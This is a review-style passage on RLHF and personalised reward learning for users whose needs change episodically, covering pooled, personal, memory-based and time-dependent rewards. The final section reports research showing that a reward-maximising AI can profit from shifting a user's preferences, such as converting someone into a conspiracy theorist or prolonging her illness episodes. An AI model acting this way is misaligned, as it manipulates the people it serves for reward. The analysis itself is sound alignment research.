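In their plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues say that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences. This seems a fair reading of the theorem if "break down" refers to average usefulness. But the mismatch concerns the answers being compared, not the people judging them. A developer could remove it by having the starting model write both answers in every pair, and still collect every judgement from people who were feeling well that day. The guarantee would then cover only those raters, and only when they feel well.

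### A good average and a bad week

An assistant can maximize average utility and still fail a person in a rare state. Suppose that episodes in the planning example make up 1% of occasions instead of 10%. The full plan (A) now has a mean utility of $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$, and the single step (B) has $0.99 \times 0.55 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.5545$. A is the best single answer, so an assistant that always gives it has a distortion of exactly 1, even though A is worth nothing to the woman during an episode.

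A defender of pooling can reasonably reply that this is the right result. If she were always given B, then over a hundred occasions she would lose 0.05 on each of 99, or 4.95 in total, and gain 1 on the other. Anyone who objects has to argue that her worst week should count for more than its share of the average, which is a dispute about fairness that no theorem about distortion can settle.

Brodkey and colleagues found the same gap between average and subgroup results in real coffee ratings from 3,369 people. They compared an untrained policy, which served four coffees equally often, with two methods that learned a single policy for everyone. Both methods raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.12 under the untrained policy and at least 1.25 under the trained ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about episodes,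 because neither method was RLHF and the groups reflected traits such as age and coffee expertise.

The second experiment favours pooling. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue as each of sixteen personas. This time the untrained policy served the worst-off group much worse than the two pooled methods did, with a distortion of 1.74 against about 1.35, partly because a third of its output consisted of two factually wrong answers that hardly any persona liked best. When pooling mostly removes answers that are bad for everyone, people in rare states benefit too. Much preference training probably does this, and critics who discuss only divided preferences tend to leave it out.

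### The best target for a single policy

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single policy that has to serve several types of people should maximise the average of their rewards. A developer may need a single policy because the system can't identify a user's type, or because a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

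Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If $r(y;u)$ explains the choices of type $u$, so does $r(y;u) + c_u$ for any constant $c_u$, and each type can have a different constant. A rule $f$ for combining the types' rewards should therefore rank answers in the same order whatever those constants are. This requires the difference $f(\mathbf{r}_2 + \mathbf{c}) - f(\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{c})$ to depend only on $\mathbf{r}_2 - \mathbf{r}_1$, where each vector lists one answer's reward for every type. Setting $\mathbf{c} = -\mathbf{r}_1$ gives $f(\mathbf{r}) = f(\mathbf{0}) + \psi(\mathbf{r})$, where $\psi$ satisfies $\psi(\mathbf{r} + \boldsymbol{\Delta}) = \psi(\mathbf{r}) + \psi(\boldsymbol{\Delta})$. Under weak conditions, such as continuity, only linear functions satisfy this equation. The rule must therefore be a weighted sum, and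 Shirali and colleagues give each person equal weight.

The woman's two states can stand in for two types. A rule that protects her worst state picks B, because B is worth at least 0.55 to her and A can be worth 0. Adding 1 to the value of both answers in an episode changes none of her choices, but it changes what the rule picks. A is now worth 0.6 in an ordinary week and 1 in an episode, while B is worth 0.55 and 2, so the rule picks A. B's average value is still higher by 0.055. A developer who has only comparisons can't know which set of numbers is right, so has no sound way to apply the worst-case rule.

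This result concerns what can be learned from comparisons. Other evidence, such as whether the woman managed to carry out any of the plan, could show how well off she is in each state and make a worst-case rule usable. The case for equal weights is also weaker for states than for people. Shirali and colleagues argue that unequal weights would count some people more than others, which needs a strong justification. But a developer who counts each episode twice for everyone, including the woman, isn't favouring anyone.

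The average also depends on how the developer measures the gaps. In their model, a person's reward gap is the log-odds of her choice, so someone who chooses erratically appears to care less. Suppose illness makes the woman's choices five times less reliable, so that $\beta$ is 5 in ordinary weeks and 1 in an episode. Her choices then imply a gap of 0.25 in favour of A in ordinary weeks and 1 in favour of B in episodes. The average is $0.9 \times 0.25 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.125$ in favour of A, although B has the higher mean utility.

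Anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal this average, and standard training follows the Borda count instead. Shirali and colleagues find a training loss that reaches the right policy if every type judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. These pairs are informative because, under Bradley–Terry choices, the odds of everyone choosing A against everyone choosing B are $e$ raised to the sum of the types' reward gaps between A and B. They also prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the remaining pairs and still be reliable. If the woman's choices were noise-free, her two states would never agree, so the loss would have no pairs to use.

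Asking each person the same question several times doesn't always reveal which of two answers has the higher average utility. If a person picks the first answer with probability $p$, the utility gap between the answers for her is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, but $d$ repeated choices reveal only the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that share all of these averages but differ in which answer has the higher average utility.

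In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) simulated a panel of "digital twins", language-model personas calibrated to real people. Standard reward fitting on pooled data disagreed with the panel's true average preferences 12% of the time, which a defender of pooling could call adequate. Aouad and colleagues reduced this to 8% with a small change, replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model predicts each choice correctly. Their method still uses pooled data and needs no record of who judged what.

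Their method provably recovers the average ranking when people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the mean. Episodic needs are very asymmetric, with many small deviations one way and a few large ones the other. In the planning example, the new loss would favor A, the majority's choice, whenever standard fitting does. Aouad and colleagues also show, under a simplifying assumption about the data, that standard fitting gives less weight to people whose choices are more decisive, whereas someone with an urgent need would want their choices to count for more.

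### Needs stated in the prompt

The most practical defence of pooled training is that it doesn't average away a need the user states, because a request that mentions a relapse is a separate prompt with its own scores. This helps only if the user mentions the relapse and the model takes it into account.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as a partial statement of what the user wants. Annotators have to guess the rest, which helps to explain why two of them may agree on the better answer only about 65% of the time. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true utility gap between two answers in the actual context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate of the gap, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. Then

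$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is the error added by using the wrong context. If a reward model is perfectly accurate for both of the woman's states but treats an episode as an ordinary week, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.05. If she mentions the episode and the model uses that information, both terms are 0.

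To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in pairs, where changing the context reverses which answer to a prompt is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the answer about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition needs the one about sales. Without the context, every model chose the better answer about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion for a good answer, but 75% when given a description of the user's situation. A much smaller reward model that the researchers trained on similar examples reached 98.5% with the criterion and 96% with the description.

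A remark such as "I've relapsed" is closer to a description of a situation than to the criterion, since the model has to infer what kind of answer is needed. The results partly support the defence. A single pooled reward model can learn to respond to stated circumstances, but ordinary training in 2024 left it much worse at this than it could have been. Some models' scores changed little when the context conflicted with their usual judgement. When instructed to score poor answers higher, one reward model still matched people's ordinary preferences on 72% of a sample of real chatbot comparisons, compared with 77% without the instruction. The models are old and the examples synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that training on context helped so much.

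### When only some people say so

Stating a need helps when people do it, but can make answers worse when they don't. Suppose the woman mentions half of her episodes, both when she judges answers and when she asks for help. Of every hundred comparisons, 5 now belong to a different prompt, leaving 90 from ordinary weeks and 5 from episodes under her usual wording. If her choices are noise-free, A wins 90 of those 95, or 94.7%, and its lead rises from 2.20 to $\log 18$, or 2.89.

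| Her usual request, with no mention of an episode | She mentions no episodes | She mentions half |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of comparisons, noise-free | 90% | 94.7% |
| A's lead in reward, noise-free | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| A's share of comparisons at $\beta = 5$ | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Chance of a full plan at $\beta = 5$, penalty weight 0.1 | 57% | 79% |

The change makes little practical difference when choices are noise-free, because A was already far ahead. It matters more when choices are noisy and the two answers were close. In the last row of the table, a woman who says nothing during an episode gets an unusable plan 79% of the time instead of 57%.

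She still gains on average. If the assistant always gives A in response to her usual request and B when she mentions an episode, her mean utility is 0.59, up from 0.54 when she mentioned none. If she mentioned every episode, it would be 0.64, which is higher than any single answer can achieve. But once she mentions more than 55% of them, the unmentioned episodes no longer affect the average enough to favor a different answer to her usual request, so even a method that estimated mean utility perfectly would choose A.

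People have many reasons not to mention a need. Gârbacea points to the work of repeatedly rewording prompts to get the desired behaviour, and that work is hardest for someone who is exhausted. She also describes the privacy risk of systems that hold intimate information. A person may not want a company to have a record of her illness or debts, though Gârbacea notes that systems can infer health and financial status from seemingly innocuous preferences. The woman may not recognise the start of a relapse, or may not think it has anything to do with planning her week. She may not know she can ask for a one-step answer, since she has only ever seen full plans. Some people are ashamed of having no money. If people are least likely to mention their worst episodes, the greatest need will be hidden where people mention none.

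If the woman doesn't say which state she is in, an assistant could also give an answer that works in both, such as a single step followed by the full plan. Suppose this answer (C) is worth 0.58 to her in ordinary weeks and 0.9 in an episode. Its mean utility is 0.612, higher than A's or B's. Noise-free pooling still ranks A first, because A beats each of the others in 90% of comparisons. At $\beta = 1$, however, the reward model would rank C first. Pooling may therefore find a good compromise, but only if her choices carry enough information about how much each answer is worth to her.

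### Shared standards and audit

Gârbacea describes another defence of pooling, though she rejects it herself. On this view, a common reward gives everyone shared standards, which make consistent expectations, fair treatment and accountability possible. If every user's model behaved differently, outsiders would struggle to audit or regulate any of them.

Consistent behaviour across users helps people with episodic needs. An auditor who suspects that the assistant gives unusable plans to people in a relapse can send the usual request of a user who relapses and see the kind of plan she would get. If the model had adapted to her, he would also need her history. She can also learn that the assistant gives a full plan unless she asks for one step, and prepare a short phrase to ask for that in bad weeks.

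But an auditor has to know what to look for. If he sends her request and judges the reply as a healthy person would, he will approve the full plan. Some public tests also pool judgements as training does. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer, then fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues point out that their distortion bounds therefore apply to its rankings, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

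Gârbacea answers the argument with "bounded personalisation", in which accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone while style and level of detail can vary. She adds that pooled systems already behave inconsistently across users and contexts. Her boundary is harder to draw for episodic needs than for taste. She lists verbosity as one of the things a system can clearly adapt and vulnerable people as one of the cases that call for safeguards. A shorter plan for a woman in a relapse falls under both.

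The shared-standards argument also fails to show that pooled training is adequate. Accountability requires a rule that outsiders can inspect and that applies to everyone, but such a rule can still call for different responses depending on the user's state. "Offer a single step when the user says that she is unwell" is as public and as easy to test as "always offer a full plan". A developer could adopt it without giving anyone a personal model, and without giving users in every state the response that suits the most common one.

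## The view that each person needs a reward or profile of their own

A system that can tell its users apart can satisfy opposite tastes. Brodkey and colleagues' two-type example showed that no single way of answering can do this. For this reason, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model should adapt to the individual. In the paper's example, 51% of users prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another.

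Let $p_h$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. A model that doesn't know who is asking can give the preferred answer at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[p_h],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[p_h])$ of the time. If it knows who is asking, the limit is $\mathbb{E}[\max(p_h,\, 1-p_h)]$, which is never lower. If everyone in the example has a firm preference, so that each $p_h$ is 0 or 1, the limit rises from 51% to 100%.

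Developers can get this gain in two main ways. They can fit part of the reward to each user's own choices, or they can have the assistant keep notes on the user and read them before it answers.

### Learning a reward from a few choices

Fitting a whole reward model to one user would take far more judgements than most people will give. The main methods therefore learn most of the model from everyone's data and fit only a small part to each person.

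Variational preference learning, described in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), represents what varies between people as a short list of numbers, $z$, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. Beyond ordinary preference data, the method needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

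First, a language model converts every prompt and answer into numbers. A small network called the encoder reads several of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over $z$, which is wide if the choices leave much in doubt. The method draws a value of $z$ from this distribution and gives it to the reward model together with a new prompt and answer, so the score becomes $r(x,y,z)$. Finally, training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

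$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons from person $h$ and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the Bradley–Terry fit from ordinary training, except that the score now depends on $z$. The second penalises the encoder for moving far from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, which keeps it from reading too much into a handful of choices.

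A new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers her $z$, and the reward model adapts without retraining. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey of two to eight questions. The system can also pick the questions that would narrow down $z$ the most, which in simulated robot tasks gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues tested their method on language models with two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest. After they removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, an ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of the choices, no better than chance, while their version predicted 74.8%. With four simulated users, the ordinary model predicted 53.5% and theirs 61.5%. Removing the agreed pairs makes pooling look as bad as it can, and the simulated users' preferences never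 change over time.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, and Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$. In some of their robot experiments, they therefore replaced each raw reward with the answer's average chance of beating the others. This is the Borda count again, now calculated within one person. It has the same weakness of measuring how often an answer wins and not by how much, which matters for rare, urgent needs.

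### Shared features and clusters

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler structure. They assume that people judge answers by the same set of features and differ only in how much weight they give to each. The reward for user $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, \mathbf{w}_h \rangle,$$

the sum of the answer's features $\phi(x,y)$, each multiplied by that user's weight for it. Training learns the features and all the raters' weights at once. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression and works with few examples. Users don't have to explain their criteria, since the method infers these from their choices.

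In the experiments, 120 simulated raters gave different weights to helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. When many of the raters had opposite tastes, a pooled reward model predicted new users' choices no better than chance, while the adapted model did about as well as it had when the raters mostly agreed. With ten comparisons per new user, the adapted model beat the large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which saw the same comparisons in their prompts, for two of the three new users and about equaled them for the third. But when the raters mostly agreed, adapting helped two of the three only a little. On a version of Poddar and colleagues' four-user test, the two methods tied at about 61.5%.

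A third approach is to sort users into clusters and fit one reward to each cluster. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses both this approach and personal weights mathematically. Choosing between the two means trading bias against variance. A reward fitted to one person's few comparisons captures her tastes but also the noise in her data. A cluster's reward is more stable because it draws on more data, but it averages over any differences within the cluster.

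Real users supply very little data. Much of the recent work uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM holds an average of about 19.5 comparisons per user, and only about ten for some users. In a test on ten of these users, a separate reward adapter for each one predicted between 50% and 59% of choices, depending on the underlying model. These adapters were a baseline for the method in *EXACT*, so personal rewards can do better, but the result shows how little there is to learn from. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt from a few examples and tests it on 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each. In *P-GenRM* (2026), the reward model writes an evaluation before giving a personal score, which makes scoring slower.

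Simulated users are not an adequate substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares personalised and pooled fine-tuning with real people as judges, finds that simulated users roughly reproduce overall rankings of models. But on individual judgements they agree with real users much less than real users agree with themselves, and they differ from one another far less than real people do. The experiments by Poddar and colleagues and by Barreto and colleagues therefore show that the methods can recover stable differences in taste when such differences exist, but they are weaker evidence of how well the methods would serve real people.

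### A stored profile in the prompt

Assistants in everyday use can personalise with less computation by keeping a user profile. The model's parameters and reward stay the same for everyone, and only the prompt changes.

*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a memory system as two operations. After a conversation, the system adds to its store by indexing the conversation or extracting facts and preferences from it. When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves the most relevant entries, often by similarity of meaning, and gives them to the model with the request. Some systems compress a history of 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to fewer than 300.

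A profile makes some hidden context visible, but notes about traits don't change from week to week. If the assistant has stored that the woman in the planning example likes a full plan, it will retrieve that note every time she asks for help, in good weeks and bad.

### A personal average can mislead

The main objection to personal rewards is that one person's average is still an average. All the users in the planning example have the same needs, so there is no disagreement between people for a personal reward to remove. If the developer fits a reward to this woman's choices alone, the full plan (A) still beats the single step (B) in 90% of comparisons. In Barreto and colleagues' model, adaptation picks the weights $\mathbf{w}$ for which

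$$\langle \phi(A) - \phi(B),\, \mathbf{w} \rangle = \log 9 \approx 2.20,$$

the same lead that A had in the pooled data. By their measure the result looks excellent, since the assistant gives her the answer she prefers 90% of the time, even though B would help her more on average.

A personal reward can even make her worse off. Suppose half of all users are like her and the other half always do better with a single step. With noise-free choices, A now wins only 45% of the pooled comparisons, so a pooled reward ranks B first. An assistant that always gives the top-ranked answer then gives her B, which is the better single answer for her. A personal reward ranks A first instead, which lowers her mean utility from 0.595 to 0.54. The other users gain nothing from the change, because they were already getting B.

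Noise in her choices can put B ahead, as it can in pooled data. But B's lead at $\beta = 1$ is so small that it takes about 7,000 comparisons to distinguish it from chance by two standard errors. A pooled dataset might contain that many, but for a user with only 20 comparisons, chance will determine the ranking.

Twenty comparisons may also miss her episodes. If episodes make up 10% of her judgements and each judgement comes from a separate occasion, there is a 12% chance that none of the twenty comes from an episode. If she is a fifth as likely to judge answers while ill, the chance is 64%. A survey of two to eight questions is worse, because she would probably answer it in one sitting and so in one state. Nine times out of ten that would be her ordinary state, even if illness didn't put her off answering.

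Clustering people doesn't help either if the clusters are based on stable traits. People with relapsing illnesses have many ordinary weeks and few bad ones, so a reward trained on a cluster of them favours the full plan. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, and *PEARL* (2026) proposes forgetting only the preferences that have changed, but these approaches mainly address drift.

However, $z$ does not mathematically have to represent a person. If the encoder were given only the choices she made during one relapse, the $z$ it inferred could describe the relapse. The encoder learns to infer traits because the training data is grouped by person.

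### Recording the episodes themselves

Defenders of profiles can reply that a profile can record how a user's needs vary instead of averaging them. For example, it can include the facts that she has a flare about one week in ten, that she can't use any part of a full plan during a flare, and that a single step helped last time.

A note like this shows how badly the full plan fails her, which no set of her choices does. With that information, an assistant could work out that B is the better single answer without knowing what state she was in today. It could also give the single step first and the full plan below it, an answer that was worth 0.612 to her on average in the earlier example. A profile can therefore help her in bad weeks even if the assistant doesn't detect them, which seems to be the strongest argument for profiles over personal rewards, at least for episodic needs.

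Some memory systems already store the kind of detail this would require. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a user's history into stretches of conversation that each concern one event, so that a decision stays together with its causes and outcome. From each stretch it extracts facts, preferences and broader principles, and records the time and source of each. When a request arrives, one component identifies what information about the user is needed, a second plans the search, and a third infers which parts of the record apply now. If preferences may have changed, the first component requests earlier and later versions of them and the contexts in which each held.

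On PersonaMem, a benchmark of long histories in which preferences change, this system scored 61.0% overall using GPT-4o-mini, compared with 53.0% for the next best system. On questions about how a preference had evolved, it scored 61.1% against 50.8%. Keeping a careful record evidently helps, but errors are still frequent. A preference that changes once is also easier to handle than one that keeps coming back.

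### Recognising that a memory no longer applies

A profile that records episodes is useful only if the assistant can tell which entries apply today. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 400 invented cases in which a later remark makes an earlier memory outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later he mentions that he has broken his leg. The researchers placed the two remarks in histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question: a direct one about whether the user still cycles to work, a misleading one that assumes he does and requests a bicycle maintenance plan, and an ordinary request for a commuting plan for the week.

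They tested nine language models, five existing memory systems and their own prototype, CUPMEM. The table shows selected results, averaged over the benchmark's two types of conflict.

| | Direct question | Misleading question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 3.8% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
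| LightMem (memory system, GPT-4o-mini) | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM (prototype, GPT-4o-mini) | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The most common error was accepting an outdated premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify the old fact as outdated, but it still accepted the premise of most questions that treated it as current. Developers have released stronger models since, so the levels may well be higher now.

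Failure to find the new information explains only part of this. LightMem retrieved the later remark for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions, but even when it did, it failed 99% of the misleading ones. When new evidence came in, LightMem often recalled the old memory, but it marked only 3.3% of those recalled old entries as needing an update. When CUPMEM stores a memory, it checks which older entries the new remark affects, including indirectly, and marks them as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

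For someone with episodic needs, the ordinary request is the relevant test, because she asks for help with her week without mentioning her illness or her usual habits. CUPMEM scored only 37.5% on such requests, well behind Gemini. "Outdated" is also the wrong label for a need that will return. The cyclist presumably goes back to his bicycle once his broken leg heals, but each case in *STALE* ends after a single change, so a system could get a perfect score by treating the old habit as permanently outdated. But CUPMEM keeps outdated entries as history, so it could in principle revive them.

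Knowing when to ignore a preference that is still accurate is a separate skill. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for something to help her sleep. The assistant remembers that she likes music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, tests whether a model given a request and a stored preference can tell if the preference should determine the answer, only inform it, or play no part.

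When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt had told all the models to consider whether the memory applied. When there were several preferences to sort, people judged every one correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%. The models' most common errors were limiting answers to what the user usually likes and padding them with suggestions based on it. They rarely failed to personalise. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but that trend is less clear than they suggest because the smallest model they tested did worst of all.

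Their remedy treats the wording of a request as evidence. For each possible intention $i$, it estimates

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m),$$

where $q$ is the request and $m$ the stored memory. The first factor is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if she had that intention, and the second is how likely the intention is, given what the assistant knows of her. In a test on failures collected from a large commercial assistant, the method fixed about 80% of them. It can't help the woman in the planning example if she uses the same words in every state. Her wording then carries no information, the first factor is equal for both intentions, and the answer depends on the second, which favours a full plan by 9 to 1.

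### Following preferences through events

*PERMA* tests whether a system can build a profile of a user whose preferences emerge and change over many conversations. Liu and colleagues had language models write histories for ten users, with more than 800 events across 20 areas of life such as travel, music and shopping. They tested ten language models that read the whole history, a basic search system, and six memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini.

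On multiple-choice questions about a single area, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 88.2% and the best memory system 81.1%. When systems had to write an answer instead, the best memory system satisfied a simulated user at the first attempt in only 54.8% of tasks, and the best first-attempt rate fell to 33.1% when a task combined several areas. When an answer left the task unfinished or a preference unmet, the simulated user gave feedback and the model tried again. One round of feedback raised the best rates to 83.0% and 65.6%.

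This suggests profiles work tolerably for people who can correct the first answer. Someone in a relapse may not have the energy to do so, and may just close the window. Planning a week also draws on several areas at once, such as health, work and money. Scores were consistently lower for media and restaurants, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how often preferences change in those areas. But the events in *PERMA* introduce or refine preferences, so it tests how well a system follows preferences as they drift and provides little evidence about preferences that lapse and return.

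### Whether people want their memories used

In these three benchmarks, researchers defined the correct answers in advance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to judge answers to their own past questions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine entries from that person's memories and once with none. The researchers then selected pairs of answers in which the memories had made a substantial difference.

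With ordinary instructions on using memory, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and otherwise saw no difference. Telling the model to use memories only when they would clearly help changed these figures to 43.3% and 40.6%, while telling it to use them wherever possible changed them to 34.6% and 49.3%. Preferences also varied by model. People favoured Claude's and GPT's answers with memories, but strongly favoured Gemini's answers without them.

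Automatic judges consistently overrated the use of memory. When people had a clear preference between two answers, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. Both judges agreed with people about as often as a rule that always picks the answer without memories. Developers who used such judges for AI feedback would train assistants to bring up a user's past more often than the user wants.

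The researchers then fitted a new reward model to people's choices, using about a dozen features of each pair, and it predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. More headings and greater length counted most in favour of an answer. Relevant memories also helped, and assumptions about the user that went beyond her question hurt. There may not be much room for improvement, since ten participants who judged the same pairs again three days later picked the same side 68% of the time overall, and 73.9% of the time where their first preference had been strong. (How much of this is noise and how much is a change in the person is a question for the evidence on variation within people.)

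This reward is also pooled. It learns from some participants how people in general like an assistant to use what it knows about them, and is then applied to others. It may be sensible to keep personal facts in the profile and share a standard for using them, but pooling still favours the majority's preferences about how those facts are used. If most people dislike reminders of their past, the shared standard will discourage the assistant from mentioning a relapse to the few who would welcome the reminder.

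### Privacy and manipulation

The profile that would help a user most in a bad week is also the most sensitive one to keep. A note that the user prefers short answers reveals little, but a dated list of relapses, or of weeks when the money ran out, could harm the user if it reached an employer, an insurer or a lender. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* responsibly told its participants to leave sensitive information out of their profiles, so the study can't show whether people want an assistant to remember their crises. The paper also warns that a predicted preference is not consent to keep or disclose personal information.

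Feng and colleagues note that more precise use of memory could make it easier to manipulate people. A record of crises adds to this risk because it shows when a person is least able to resist pressure. A reward fitted to the person's own ratings does not protect them either, since *PRISM-X* reports that in short evaluations users reward some traits whose long-term consequences raise serious concerns. An assistant could limit the harm by storing what helps, such as "offer one step first when I say it's a bad week", instead of what happened. That reveals much less, but the user then has to say when they are having a bad week.

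## The view that the reward should follow a person's current state

A user profile describes a person in general, even if it notes that she has bad weeks. Some researchers think developers should instead learn a reward that depends on the person's state at a particular time. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, write this reward as $R(x, y; u_t)$, the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ for a user whose state at time $t$ is $u_t$. The user's past conversations matter only as evidence about $u_t$.

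On this view, the woman in the planning example should get the full plan (A) in ordinary weeks and the single step (B) during an episode. Her mean utility would then be 0.64, the same as if she mentioned every episode. But an assistant has to infer her state from limited evidence, and its response may also change that state.

### Rewards that an assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. The model consists of the possible situations $s$, the available actions $a$, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected total reward.

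Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states $\theta$. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition probabilities become

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Because the action $a_t$ appears in this expression, what the agent does now can affect how the person judges things later.

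The most natural way to follow a person's current state is to judge each moment by the reward function she has at that moment and maximise the sum, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing her than it can without changing her, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her.

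The planning example has the same problem. A well-informed assistant gets 0.6 in each ordinary week and 1 in each week of an episode, so its total rises if her episodes last longer. The scale measures how well an answer meets her need, but doesn't account for the fact that she would rather not have the need. A developer could subtract a penalty for being ill, but couldn't use comparisons to determine how large it should be, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

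Systems that plan only one answer ahead have less scope for this kind of influence, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon doesn't remove it. Clickbait scores well immediately, while the resulting loss of users' trust shows up only over a longer period.

### More weight for recent judgements

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change how direct preference optimisation uses old data. They record when each judgement was made and let the reward depend on time. To estimate the reward at the present time $T$, they minimise

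$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{c,i}, T) - r(x_i, y_{r,i}, T)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of judgement $i$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a weight that shrinks as a judgement ages. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary loss. They then replace the reward with the expression from direct preference optimisation.

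Their theorem bounds the regret, which is how much less expected reward the trained model earns at time $T$ than the best model would. For a simple class of models with $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, the regret is

$$\tilde{O}\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $B_T$ caps the total distance that the true parameters travel over the whole period. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data. When preferences never change, standard methods need only four times as much.

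Son and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters, on data with simulated drift. In one experiment, one reward model labelled pairs of responses before a certain date and another labelled those after it. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, their method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the new preferences than methods that ignored dates. In another experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinion towards German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Their method predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. It did no worse than those methods when preferences did not change.

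These simulations all move preferences in one direction and test only the final ones, so old judgements that conflict with new ones count as wrong. The regret bound is also of little use when needs recur. $B_T$ adds up all movement, so returning to an earlier state increases it as much as leaving did. If a woman keeps swinging between the same two states, $B_T$ and $n$ both grow in proportion to time in this model. The bound then grows like $n^{1/4}$, so it gets worse as she supplies more data.

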